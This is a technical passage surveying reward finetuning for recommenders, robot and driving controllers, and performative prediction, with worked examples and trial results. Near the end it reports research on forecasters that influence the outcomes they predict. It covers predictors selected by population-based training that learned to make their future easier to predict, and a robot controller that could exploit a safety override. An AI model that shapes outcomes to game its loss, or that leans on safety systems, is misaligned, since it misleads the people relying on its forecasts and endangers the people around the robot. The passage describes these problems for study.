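The predictions can also be wrong. If the true chance of a reply to post A is 2%, its score with the old weight should be 0.295, and post B should come first. Or the predictions and weights may be fine, but replies may be the wrong signal. Suppose the developer chose 13.5 to reward conversation, and three quarters of the replies to post A are insults. If only the other replies count, post A scores 0.16.

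A developer can fix inaccurate predictions with better training and a wrong weight by editing one number. A wrong signal is harder to fix, because the developer needs data on something the system doesn't yet record.

### Pairwise preferences before language models

Sorting depends only on which score is higher, so a developer can train a ranker on comparisons instead of labels. Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012), in *BPR*, a paper first presented in 2009, introduced Bayesian Personalized Ranking for this purpose. If s(u, i) is the score of item i for user u, the method assumes

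P(u prefers i to j) = σ( s(u, i) − s(u, j) )

This is the Bradley–Terry formula. Training minimises

L = −Σ log σ( s(u, i) − s(u, j) ) + λ‖θ‖²

where the sum runs over pairs in which the user has viewed item i but not item j, and the last term keeps the parameters small. Apart from that term, it is the loss that developers later used to train reward models for language models. The difference is that a recommender needs no second stage. Its scores rank the items directly, so the reward model is the finished product.

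The method assumes, without asking users, that they prefer every item they viewed to every item they didn't. A user who has viewed 10 items out of 10,000 supplies 10 × 9,990 = 99,900 pairs, and many will be wrong because the user never came across the unviewed item. Rendle and colleagues acknowledge that unviewed items include both items the user doesn't want and items the user hasn't discovered. They still favor pairs over the usual alternative, which labels viewed items 1 and all others 0. A model flexible enough to fit those labels perfectly would give every unviewed item a 0, so it couldn't rank the items it is supposed to recommend.

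The method is also closely related to DPO. Suppose a ranker turns its scores for a fixed list into probabilities, each proportional to the exponential of the item's score. The log-ratio of two probabilities is then the difference between the two scores, and the DPO loss becomes

−log σ( β · [ (sᵢ − sⱼ) − (s⁰ᵢ − s⁰ⱼ) ] )

where s⁰ is the reference model's score. If β = 1 and the reference model scores all items equally, this is the same loss again. Both losses keep falling as the gap between two items grows. That does no harm if the program only sorts by this score, but if the score is one term in a weighted sum, it can gradually drown out the others.

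### Asking users whether they are satisfied

Viewing and clicking are weak evidence of satisfaction, so some platforms ask users directly whether they are satisfied. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes EASQ, a ranker at the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou. A small panel below some videos shows the question "Are you satisfied with this video?", and users can answer that they are satisfied, dissatisfied or uncertain.

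The answers are rare. The panel appears on about 0.5% of video views, and users click on fewer than 2% of the panels, so a million views yield fewer than 100 answers. If the team simply added these answers to the training data, clicks and watch times would far outnumber them.

EASQ therefore has separate parameters for each kind of data. The main network learns from behaviour, using the pairwise loss of Rendle and colleagues. A second set of parameters learns only from pairs of questionnaire answers. It includes its own output network and small low-rank matrices that add a correction to the main network's internal features. Each part can use the other's features, but training one part doesn't change the other's parameters.

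A third loss, modelled on DPO, trains the main ranker on users' stated preferences. It replaces the policy's probabilities with the main ranker's scores, and the reference model's with the satisfaction network's scores. Unlike an ordinary reference model, the satisfaction network can't hold the ranker near its starting point, because it keeps learning from the same answers. It mainly changes how much weight each pair gets in the training update. Suppose the main ranker scores two videos equally, and the satisfaction network scores the preferred one nine times as high as the other. With the team's β of 0.1, the pair's weight is 0.55, compared with 0.50 if the satisfaction network had scored them equally. The loss therefore seems to work much like plain pairwise training on the answers.

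In offline tests, EASQ ranked a preferred video first in 47.7% of cases in one part of the app and 51.1% in another, compared with 46.9% and 48.1% for the best rival. All the rankers used questionnaire answers, so the comparison shows that EASQ uses them better, but not how much the answers themselves improve the ranking.

The team then ran EASQ on 5.1% of the platform's main traffic for seven days. The table shows the changes relative to the existing ranker.

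| Measure | First part of the app | Second part |
|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.93% | +0.53% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.65% | −1.13% |
| Watch time | +0.56% | +0.46% |
| Time in the app | +0.40% | +0.34% |
| Videos forwarded | +2.18% | +2.05% |

Li and colleagues call these gains statistically significant but give no confidence intervals. Satisfaction and engagement rose together, which fits the team's earlier finding that users who say they are satisfied with a video also engage with it more than usual. The test therefore doesn't show what EASQ would do where the two conflict. The panel appears only after a user has watched for seven seconds or through half of the video, so people who swipe away immediately never see it.

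### Inferring satisfaction from behaviour

*MTRec* (2025) tries to estimate users' satisfaction from their behaviour, without asking them. It assumes that users act to maximise their total satisfaction over time, and uses inverse reinforcement learning to work out which rewards would explain their actions. For example, someone who clicks on a news story because of its headline and then avoids similar stories probably got little satisfaction from the first one.

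The inferred reward then adds a term to the ranker's usual loss for predicting clicks. If F is the predicted chance of a click, the extra term is

−κ · [ r(click) · F + r(skip) · (1 − F) ]

where κ is a weight and r is the inferred reward. This pushes F up when clicking seems to satisfy the user more than skipping, and down otherwise. Suppose users click on a story half the time, and κ · ( r(click) − r(skip) ) = −0.5. The full loss is then lowest at F = 0.38. The output is no longer an honest estimate of the chance of a click, since part of the judgment about value has moved from the formula into the prediction. Anyone who later multiplies F by a weight should know this.

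In a seven-day test on a short-video platform with tens of millions of daily users, average viewing time rose by about 7%. This is a large gain, but the paper starts from the premise that behaviour can misrepresent what users want, and viewing time is a measure of behaviour. The test could not distinguish a ranker that gave people what they wanted from one that made them watch longer and regret it.

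*MTRec* acknowledges that checking the inferred rewards directly is almost impossible, because nobody has recorded the true ones. As indirect evidence, it reports that the rewards fall over a user's first ten steps, as they would if people got tired. It also finds low rewards for many actions that users took, and interprets this as a mismatch between actions and preferences. Errors in the reward model could also produce these low rewards, and even a small questionnaire could help distinguish the two explanations.

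### Five rankings on three platforms

Neither test measured effects beyond the platform. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five rankings designed to reduce affective polarisation, which is dislike of the opposing party combined with attachment to one's own. The team recruited 9,386 Americans who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a computer, and ran the trial from September 2024 to February 2025, around the presidential election. A browser extension intercepted each feed and sent its posts to the team's server, which returned a changed feed. The team chose two of the rankings itself and the other three through a competition.

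The table shows effects relative to a control group that kept the platforms' own rankings. Polarisation and user experience are in standard deviations, with standard errors in brackets. The user experience index includes whether people had learned something useful or seen something that affected them badly.

| Ranking | What it does | Polarisation | User experience | Minutes per day, all platforms |
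|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moves up posts with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | −0.015 (0.019) | −0.025 (0.019) | −0.26 (0.15) |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moves down insults, outrage and similar content | −0.042 (0.017) | −0.016 (0.019) | −0.06 (0.15) |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | −0.020 (0.019) | −0.064 (0.017) | +0.06 (0.12) |
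| Diverse Approval | Replaces political posts with ones likely to interest both parties | −0.011 (0.018) | −0.010 (0.018) | −0.30 (0.14) |
| Add News | Inserts news from 95 credible and varied sources | −0.044 (0.017) | −0.068 (0.018) | −0.03 (0.17) |

The first two rankings are a real case of the two-post example, because they weight the same kind of classifier scores differently. The first averages six positive qualities. The second takes that average and subtracts half the average of each of two groups of negative qualities. Suppose the angrier of two comments scores 0.5 on the positive qualities and 0.4 on each negative group, while the other scores 0.3 and 0.05. The first ranking puts the angrier comment on top, by 0.5 to 0.3, but the second reverses the order, by 0.25 to 0.10. Only the second ranking reduced polarisation significantly, although the difference between the two could be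 due to chance.

Averaged over all five, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.003 to 0.051. Part of this index is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other, each rated from 0 to 100. The gap fell by 1.5 points from an average of about 40, but the interval runs from a fall of 3.0 to a rise of 0.1. Stray and colleagues estimate that a 1.5-point fall would undo about two and a half years of the long-term rise in polarisation.

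The evidence that polarisation fell is fairly weak. The team registered ten main outcomes in advance, and a strict correction for testing all ten would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005. The fall in polarisation, with a p-value of about 0.02, would no longer be significant, though the decline in user experience of 0.038 standard deviations still would be. Among people who hadn't used X before the trial began, polarisation fell by only 0.015 (standard error 0.016). The trial found no significant effect on well-being, empathy, news knowledge or support for political violence.

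### Did engagement fall?

Stray and colleagues report that daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook (standard error 0.13) and 0.20 minutes on Reddit (0.07), and rose by 0.32 minutes on X (0.08). They conclude that a ranking can reduce polarisation without necessarily reducing engagement.

These averages seem to reflect mainly the two bridging rankings, since the paper's tables give almost exactly the same estimates for those two alone as for all five together. This is probably because the regression compares treated and control users with the same start date, and most control users started on the same date as the bridging groups. The simple average over the five rankings is −0.29 minutes on Facebook, −0.12 on Reddit and +0.13 on X. Diverse Approval reduced time on X by 0.51 minutes.

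The published estimate for the three platforms combined is that time spent fell by 0.19 minutes a day, or about 2% of the average. The interval runs from a fall of 0.40 minutes to a rise of 0.03. Kuaishou's team counted a 0.4% rise in time in the app as a clear success, so a company might consider a 2% fall a substantial loss.

### Earlier trials

Stray's team built on a shorter trial on X, reported in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025). The trial followed 1,256 people for ten days and changed their feeds in the last seven. A language model checked each political post for eight signs of hostility, such as support for undemocratic practices or distrust of the other side, and flagged posts with at least four. One experiment moved flagged posts down the feed,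 and the other added more of them.

People who saw fewer flagged posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on the 100-point scale (95% interval 0.2 to 4.1). Those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder (0.2 to 4.8). These figures measure only warmth towards the other party, so they aren't directly comparable with the 1.5-point change in the gap. The two effects were similar in size, which is odd because the first experiment cut exposure by 91% and the second raised it by only 23%. Inserted posts may have more influence than missing ones, or the estimates may be imprecise.

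Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on engagement and expect any effect to be small. But people in the reduced-exposure group reposted 0.46% of posts, compared with 0.74% in its control group. The trial couldn't distinguish this drop of more than a third from chance, so it provides little evidence about engagement.

Larger experiments with Meta during the 2020 election found no effect on polarisation. Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* lists three changes that left political attitudes the same: less content from like-minded sources, fewer reshared posts, and feeds in reverse chronological order. People with chronological feeds spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram and saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, according to IDDP's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a summary from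 an institute at George Washington University.

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* attributes the difference to what each trial changed. This is plausible because a chronological feed does not distinguish thoughtful posts from hateful ones, and content from the other side can be thoughtful or hateful, whereas the later trials selected posts for their tone or content. But the effects the later trials found are so small that differences in platform, year and sample could also explain the difference in results.

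These trials changed the order or content of feeds after the platform's own models had made their predictions. None of them finetuned a recommender, so they test the objective and not a training method. A platform that trained its ranker to raise a "bridging" score would also face over-optimisation, because the ranker and the people who write posts would both adapt to the classifier's mistakes. Before the trial, Stray and colleagues had to drop a classifier for nuance because it mostly responded to the length of a comment, and a ranker trained on it would have learned to promote long comments.

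On the other hand, the trials may underestimate what a platform could achieve. The extension didn't affect phones, where people do most of their scrolling, and 9,386 users are too few to change what journalists and politicians post.

### Whose preferences should count?

Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which people show by what they choose, from stated preferences, which they express when asked. Clicks and watch time are revealed preferences, and questionnaire answers are stated ones. Revealed preferences are plentiful, and people can't easily fake how they spend an evening. But they include headlines that people regret clicking on. Stated preferences can correct for regret, although few people answer, and a question about one video doesn't ask whether the whole hour was well spent. (A recommender can also change what people want, which makes both kinds of evidence harder to interpret.)

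People can also be satisfied with a feed that misleads them. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* describes an experiment in which 1,000 Americans gave their views on six topics, read a feed of three short posts and gave their views again. Ranking posts by their popularity with a person's own political side led to the least accurate and most polarised beliefs of all the rankings tested, but participants rated these feeds as more insightful. These feeds were very small, but the result suggests that training on satisfaction alone could make this problem worse.

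Add News had the opposite effect, reducing polarisation but giving people a worse experience. A developer has to decide how much worse an experience to accept for a given reduction in polarisation. Clicks and questionnaires cannot settle this, because part of the benefit goes to people who never see the feed.

Lower polarisation is also a debatable goal for society. Stray and colleagues say they want to make political conflict constructive, not remove it. They also cite researchers who find little evidence that affective polarisation leads to support for political violence or undemocratic behaviour. If those researchers are right, the polarisation index is a weak proxy for the harms people fear from social media.

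One answer is to let users choose which values their feeds promote. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) scores posts by how strongly they express each value in a standard psychological theory of basic human values, and lets users set how much each value counts. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, users could build feeds that matched their own values and differed substantially from their engagement-based feeds. A company or research team doesn't have to choose the values for everyone, and the method needs no finetuning if the classifiers that score the posts are good enough.

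User control works less well when one person's feed affects other people. Someone who enjoys hostile posts can choose to see more of them, and the people those posts target have no say in that choice. In Piccardi's trial, the researchers chose the ranking, and 74% of participants noticed no effect on their experience, so a platform could make the same change without most users realising it. The Copenhagen researchers suggest regulation, since platforms may resist rankings that threaten their income. Members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge are instead building feeds that users of Bluesky, a rival to X, can choose for themselves, but the people who choose a less hostile feed may already be the least hostile users.

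## How does reward finetuning carry over to deterministic controllers?

A controller's output changes its next input, so a developer has to judge each action by everything that follows it. Developers do this for deterministic controllers in two main ways. They can train a second network to estimate the long-term value of each action, then update the controller using that network's gradient. Or they can add noise to the actions during training and use an ordinary policy gradient, as several recent teams have done with robot models and driving planners.

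### Why errors accumulate

A detector that fails on 1% of images gets about 99 out of 100 right, because a mistake on one image doesn't affect the next. A robot arm that makes an irreversible mistake on 1% of its steps completes a 100-step task only 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 37% of the time. Small mistakes matter too. If the arm drifts to one side, its camera shows a view that is missing from the training data, so the next action will probably be worse. (AIFS Single also takes its own outputs as inputs, but its forecasts don't change the weather.)

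Tan, Dou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interactive Post-Training for Vision-Language-Action Models* that imitating an expert's recorded actions more accurately doesn't necessarily raise the success rate. The reward for success applies to the whole trajectory, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. If the arm drops a cup at step 90, no label shows which earlier action caused it.

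### The deterministic policy gradient

Let x be the state, a = f(x; θ) the controller's action, and Q(x, a) the average total reward if the controller takes action a now and follows f afterwards. Rewards t steps ahead count γᵗ times as much, where γ is slightly below 1. If V(x) = Q(x, f(x; θ)) is the value of following the controller from state x, then

Q(x, a) = r(x, a) + γ · E[ V(x′) ]

where x′ is the next state. The parameters affect V(x) through the current action and through all later ones, so the chain rule gives

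∇θV(x) = ∇θf(x) · ∇ₐQ(x, a) + γ · E[ ∇θV(x′) ], at a = f(x)

The last term has the same form one step later. Substituting the equation into itself repeatedly gives the gradient of the total reward J:

∇θJ = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · ∇θf(xₜ) · ∇ₐQ(xₜ, a) ], at a = f(xₜ)

This is the deterministic policy gradient, which Silver, Lever and colleagues (2014) derived in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms*. Researchers had believed that it didn't exist, or that computing it required a model of the environment. The formula has no separate term for how new parameters change the states the controller visits, because Q already includes the effect of each action on later states.

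For example, a robot starts 1 metre to the right of a line and has two moves to reach it. Each move is −θ times its distance from the line, and the only reward is minus the squared distance at the end. With θ = 0.5, the robot moves to 0.5 metres and then to 0.25. The first move earns no immediate reward, but it still contributes half of the gradient. Its ∇θf is −1 and its ∇ₐQ is −0.25, and their product is 0.25. For the second move, both are −0.5, so the product is again 0.25. The sum, 0.5, equals the derivative of the final reward, −(1 − θ)⁴, with respect to θ.

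### What happens as the noise vanishes

With Gaussian noise of scale s on the action, the ordinary policy gradient at one state is

E[ Q(x, f + s · ε) · ε ] / s · ∇θf

For a single action and small s, Q(x, f + s · ε) is approximately Q + sε · Q′ + ½s²ε² · Q″, where Q and its derivatives are taken at f. Multiplying by ε/s and averaging leaves only Q′, because ε and ε³ have mean zero and ε² has mean one. As s shrinks, the ordinary policy gradient therefore approaches the deterministic policy gradient, ∇ₐQ · ∇θf. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (Na and Lee, 2026) gives a derivation of this kind, and Silver and colleagues prove the limit for a wide class of noise.

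The averages agree in the limit, but the policy gradient's average gets harder to estimate as s shrinks, because the policy gradient divides random variation in the measured return by s. If the return varies by 1 for reasons unrelated to the current action, that variation adds an error of about 10 to each sample when s = 0.1, and about 100 when s = 0.01. The deterministic formula avoids this by using the slope of Q directly.

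### Learning the critic

Nobody knows Q for a real robot, so developers train a network Q̂, called a critic, to estimate it. After the robot takes action a and receives reward r, training adjusts Q̂ to reduce the error

δ = r + γ · Q̂(x′, f(x′)) − Q̂(x, a)

The critic is a differentiable surrogate for the long-term reward, so the controller can exploit its mistakes. Silver and colleagues warn that following an approximate critic may not improve the controller. They show that some simple critics, linear in the difference between a and f(x), give the right gradient if their slopes are fitted correctly. Larger networks lack this guarantee but can still work well. In *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015) solved more than 20 simulated physics tasks with DDPG, using the same network design and settings for all of them.

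The critic is also the reason a deterministic controller still needs noise while it collects data. If the robot always takes the action f(x), the critic learns the value of only one action in each state. If that value is 5, the estimates 5 + (a − f(x)) and 5 − (a − f(x)) for an action a both fit it, but training on the first would increase the controller's action and training on the second would reduce it. The robot can find out which estimate is right by trying a few nearby actions.

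In the formula for δ, a is the noisy action the robot took, while f(x′) is the action it would take without noise. The critic therefore estimates the value of the noise-free controller. This avoids the problem in the lorry-loading example, where training found the best centre for the noise instead of the best fixed output. The method also needs no action probabilities, so it can reuse data from older controllers, although Silver and colleagues drop one term from the gradient to make this practical.

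The critic can still fail when the reward jumps. Na and Lee trained DDPG on a problem with a single state, where only actions close to 0.5 earn a reward. The critic's slope was irregular because it had been trained to predict values accurately, but not slopes. To address this, they added noise back to the actions, averaged the critic's value over them, and estimated the slope from values alone. This helped in most tasks where rewards changed in discrete steps and remained competitive when rewards were smooth.

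### Robot models that return one action

Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and return a robot's movements. Some generate these movements from a distribution, but the 7-billion-parameter OpenVLA-OFT outputs them directly and is trained to minimize absolute error. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that the best output under this loss is the median of each coordinate, taken separately. Suppose a robot has three joints, and each of three demonstrations moves a different one. Every joint stays still in two of the three demonstrations, so the medians are all zero and the robot doesn't move.

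Tan and colleagues finetuned OpenVLA-OFT in simulation with a reward of 1 for completing a task and 0 for failing. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports that they turned the model's output into a distribution by adding a small network that predicts the width of Laplace noise around the original output. The model attempts each task several times from the same starting position. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the others, so if one attempt out of four succeeds, it gets an advantage of 1 and the failures get −⅓ each. PPO then trains the model on these advantages.

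Finetuning raised the success rate on the LIBERO benchmark from 96.7% to 97.5%, which removed about a quarter of the failures. The high starting rate left little room for improvement and little training signal. If all tasks were equally difficult, all eight attempts in a group would succeed 76% of the time, and the program discards such groups because all their advantages are zero. QueST, a smaller model that outputs actions as tokens, gained 10.9 points on average. In a test with only one demonstration, finetuning raised success from below 4% to over 97% in 15 rounds, though the method needs the starting model to succeed occasionally.

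The team did not use a critic because one for such a large model would need similar capacity, and a single reward at the end of a long task gives a critic a very noisy training signal.

### Driving planners

*WorldRFT* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) applied GRPO to a planner that returns one route for the next few seconds. It treated the route as the centre of a Gaussian distribution and trained a second network to predict the distribution's width. A point on a sampled route has a reward of −1 if the car hits another road user there and 0 otherwise. The planner outputs the change in position at each half-second, so an early change shifts every later point. Each change is therefore scored on the rewards at its own point and all the points after it.

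| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes: collision rate | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| nuScenes: distance from the human driver's route | 0.47 m | 0.48 m |
| NavSim: overall score | 87.0 | 87.8 |
| NavSim: staying on drivable surfaces | 96.0 | 96.8 |
| NavSim: time to collision | 94.0 | 94.0 |

After reward finetuning, the planner copies the human driver slightly less closely but hits other road users less often. The paper's headline figure, an 83% fall in collisions, compares the finished planner with another team's model. Reward finetuning itself cut the collision rate from 0.15% to 0.05%, and at rates this low, a few scenes can change the result considerably.

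These tests also reveal little about how errors accumulate. On nuScenes, the recorded drive continues whatever the planner proposes. NavSim's developers call their simulation non-reactive, meaning that other drivers don't brake or swerve in response to the planner. *Plan-R1* (2025) addresses this by training a planner in traffic that does react, controlled by a frozen copy of the pretrained model. It also divides GRPO's advantages by a fixed constant instead of each group's standard deviation. Dividing by the standard deviation can make a group of routes that differ only slightly in comfort count as much as a group in which one route ends in a crash.

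The pretrained planner gives only one route, so Yang and colleagues had no reference distribution for a KL penalty. They instead used a penalty based on how unlikely that route is under the new distribution. In one dimension, the penalty is ½( log s² + d²/s² ) plus a constant, where d is the distance between the old and new predictions and s is the width of the new distribution. With a fixed width, this is the usual squared distance. But their width can change, and the penalty is lowest at s = d. If the planner increases the width as it moves away from the old prediction, the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the distance. If the planner hasn't moved, the penalty pushes the width towards zero, which discourages exploration. Fixing the width in the penalty would avoid both effects.

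### Comparing trajectories

A collision is easy to detect, but no simple rule captures whether a robot moves too abruptly or passes too close to people. Developers can show judges two short clips, called segments, and ask which they prefer. The reward model r scores each step, and the Bradley–Terry formula compares the totals:

P(segment A preferred to B) = σ( Σ r(xₜ, aₜ) over A − Σ r(xₜ, aₜ) over B )

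Training on many pairs of clips distributes credit among the steps. If judges reject clips containing a sudden jerk and otherwise have no preference, the simplest way to fit their choices is to give the jerk a low reward. The clips in a pair must be the same length, because otherwise adding a constant to every step's reward would change the predicted choice.

In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) asked five volunteers to make a total of 400 comparisons between pairs of animations of a robot arm opening a window. The screen also showed each animation's score under the task's true reward as a guide for close cases, so the labels are not purely human judgments. Still, in one comparison most volunteers preferred the animation with the lower score. The team suggests that a high-scoring movement can look clumsy.

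A controller with two or three adjustable gains may not need a reward for each step. A person can compare whole runs with different settings, and a program can use those comparisons to fit a preference score directly to the settings. The same approach could tune the cost weights in model predictive control, which plans a short way ahead at every step.

### Why finetuning a reward model can fail

Learning a reward from demonstrations before finetuning it on preferences could reduce the number of comparisons needed, which are slow to collect. When Cao and colleagues tried this on a simulated button-pressing task, the controller's success rate stalled at 20%. They first trained the reward model on 50 demonstrations with a squared-error loss. When they switched to the preference loss after 400,000 steps, the gradient fell almost to zero and the model stopped changing. They attribute this to the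 difference in scale and direction between the two losses' gradients. Another possible cause is that the pretrained model's bounded output had saturated, so changes in its parameters barely affected the score.

Their solution keeps the original reward r₀ fixed and learns a correction r′:

r(x, a) = r₀(x, a) + r′(x, a, r₀(x, a))

The controller reached 100% when the same imitation reward served as the original reward, r₀. A person or a language model can also write r₀ as a formula. The table shows success on the button task when a simulated judge gave some wrong answers.

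| Reward model | 10% wrong answers | 15% wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 16.0% | 2.3% |
| Imitation reward plus correction | 46.5% | 28.8% |
| Hand-written reward plus correction | 98.8% | 46.0% |
| Language model's reward plus correction | 91.3% | 48.7% |

Even a hand-written reward with its sign reversed led to 100% success on this task. The correction takes r₀ as an input, so it can learn that lower values are better. On a door-unlocking task, however, learning was slower with the reversed reward than with no original reward.

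In *FLoRA*, Marta, Holk and colleagues (2025) found a different failure. Reward models finetuned on a few hundred comparisons or fewer learned the new preference but forgot the original task. For example, a robot that should close a drawer from the right might push the table instead. Their method also freezes the original model and trains only small low-rank matrices added to its weights, whereas SURF, a rival method, augments the preference data. They tested their method in 20 real trials on Spot, a four-legged robot that had to follow a person while staying on one side.

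| Method | Task success | Near-collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Full finetuning | 10% | 20% |
| SURF | 75% | 40% |
| Low-rank finetuning | 65% | 10% |

The difference in success between SURF and low-rank finetuning amounts to two trials, but full finetuning clearly damaged the original skill.

### A controller that already has a distribution

In *FDPP*, Chen, Jha and colleagues (2025) finetuned a diffusion policy, a diffusion model that generates sequences of actions. Its denoising steps already have Gaussian distributions, so they could use PPO and a KL penalty without adding anything to the model. They fitted each reward model to 1,024 labelled pairs of single states instead of segments. One task was to push a T-shaped block to a target while avoiding a forbidden area, and the other two were to stack blocks more neatly.

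| Preference | Result before | Result after | Task success before | Task success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the area | 0% of runs | 100% of runs | 98% | 90% |
| Smaller gap between block centres | 3.9 cm | 0.9 cm | 88% | 92% |
| Smaller angle between blocks | 33° | 21° | 88% | 96% |

(The paper describes the first result as the share of runs that entered the area, but the longer routes after finetuning fit a share that avoided it.) Avoiding the area conflicted with speed, and the average run became twice as long. The reward covered only the new preference, so the KL penalty had to preserve the original skill. With a low penalty, the robot succeeded in pushing the block far less often, and with a high one, it barely changed its route.

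A deterministic controller could use the same reward models, with a critic or added noise to improve its actions and a squared-distance penalty in place of the KL divergence. But it would have to choose one route around the area. A diffusion policy can keep both a left and a right route, so it avoids averaging two good routes into a bad one.

### Exploring on hardware

Random actions that are harmless in simulation can break a real robot's gripper or injure someone. In one of Cao and colleagues' tasks, a simulated arm learned to pick up a cube and carry it to a target in 1,000,000 steps. At 20 steps per second, the same training would take a real arm about 14 hours of continuous motion. At one damaging collision every 50,000 steps, it would have 20 by the end of training. Evolution strategies avoid jitter between steps because each copy of the controller acts consistently, but a bad copy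 can still crash the arm.

Training in simulation avoids these problems, and the results can transfer. Cao and colleagues ran their controllers on a real arm without further training. After 800,000 simulated steps, the controller trained with a residual reward succeeded at the cube task 95% of the time, while the one trained on preferences alone never did. Simulated judges had supplied the preferences in both cases. But a controller trained this way can only learn the simulator's physics. In Marta and colleagues' drawer task, the real drawer's spring behaved differently from the simulated one, so no method fully closed the drawer, and the best pushed it only 2.6 cm.

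Logged data come from the real machine and require no new exploration. A critic can learn from them, but its estimates are reliable only near the actions in the log. A squared-distance penalty can keep the controller close to those actions, but it also limits how much the controller can improve. Logs of skilled operators also contain few mistakes, so they offer little information about how to recover from one.

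For most robots, it seems sensible to train in simulation first, then use logged data to correct the simulator, and then explore on hardware only with small amounts of noise and an independent safety system. Spot's safety system takes over when the robot gets too close to an obstacle, and Marta and colleagues counted each takeover as a near-collision. Developers who train on hardware should also penalize each takeover in the reward, because otherwise the controller could learn to walk straight at people until the safety system stops it.

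## What if a prediction changes the outcome it predicts?

A traffic forecast can change the traffic, because drivers avoid a road if they expect a jam. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences its own target. In one of their examples, a bank predicts that a customer is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A performative predictor can lower its loss by describing the world better or by making the world easier to predict.

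### The correct forecast and the best-scoring one

Suppose a newspaper forecasts that a factory will close with probability q, and some workers and suppliers leave when they read this. The true probability then becomes p = 0.1 + 0.6q. The forecast is correct only if q = p, which gives q = 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. The expected squared error is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = 0.1 + 0.4q − 0.2q²

| Published forecast | True probability | Expected squared error |
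|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.1000 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.2500 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.3000 |

Announcing that the factory will certainly stay open is wrong, but it gives the lowest error. This is because the announcement lowers the true probability of closure to 10%, and an event with a 10% chance is easier to predict than one with a 25% chance.

Perdomo and colleagues define both kinds of forecast for any predictor. Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results when people act on the predictions of a predictor with parameters θ. The predictor is stable if no other parameters would have a lower loss on D(θ). It is optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, which is a predictor's average loss on the data that results from its own predictions. Here the stable forecast is 0.25 and the optimal one is 0.

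*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) develops ways to minimise performative risk directly, because stable models can be far from optimal. Minimising it makes sense if the loss includes everything the developer cares about, but squared error measures only accuracy, and the most predictable outcome can be terrible. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a newspaper forecasts a bank run, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each match the resulting probability of a run. The paper's formula implies that the newspaper would get the lowest squared error, 0.054, by announcing that a run is certain, which would raise the true probability to about 95%.

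Stable predictions can also be useless. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can perfectly match the probabilities it brings about and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

### When does finetuning reward influence?

The slope of the expected error in the factory example has two parts:

2(q − p) + 0.6 · (1 − 2q)

The term 2(q − p) measures how far the forecast is from the truth. The rest comes from the forecast's influence on the factory. At the stable forecast of 0.25, the first part is 0 and the second is 0.3, so lowering the forecast still improves the score.

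Training on a fixed dataset omits the influence part, even with a policy gradient, because new predictions can't change recorded outcomes. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train a language model on more than 2,100 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The questions had already been resolved, so every forecast sampled for a question was scored against the same outcome. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) also rewards forecasts once events resolve. Such training doesn't reward influence as long as nobody acts on the forecasts before the events resolve.

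With live outcomes, the result depends on the training method. Suppose the newspaper publishes a forecast of 0.1, observes how often similar factories close, and retrains on those outcomes as fixed labels. With repeated retraining, its forecasts rise from 0.1 to 0.16, 0.196 and 0.218, and approach 0.25. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable predictor if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. If the response is too strong, retraining can fail to settle. For example, if drivers avoid a road so readily that a forecast of q makes the chance of a jam 1 − q, a forecast that starts at 0.2 alternates between 0.2 and 0.8.

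A policy gradient or an evolution strategy would include the influence part if the developer published the varied forecasts and scored each by what happened next. In the factory example, this would push the forecast towards 0. Choosing between finished models can have the same effect. If three versions trained on old data forecast 0, 0.25 and 0.5, a developer who keeps the version with the lowest live error will keep the one that forecasts 0.

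### Simulated predictors that changed their users

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests whether training methods exploit such opportunities. In the simplest test, a predictor forecasts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best forecast for each is 0. But a forecast above 0.5 for the first number removes all variation from the second at the next step. If both numbers have a variance of 1, a forecast just above 0.5 raises the current expected squared error on the first number from 1 to about 1.25 and lowers the next error on the second from 1 to 0.

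Predictors trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never made their own future easier to predict. Further experiments added population-based training, which trains many copies in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the predictors often did make their future easier to predict, although the loss was the same, because selection favoured the copies that had done so.

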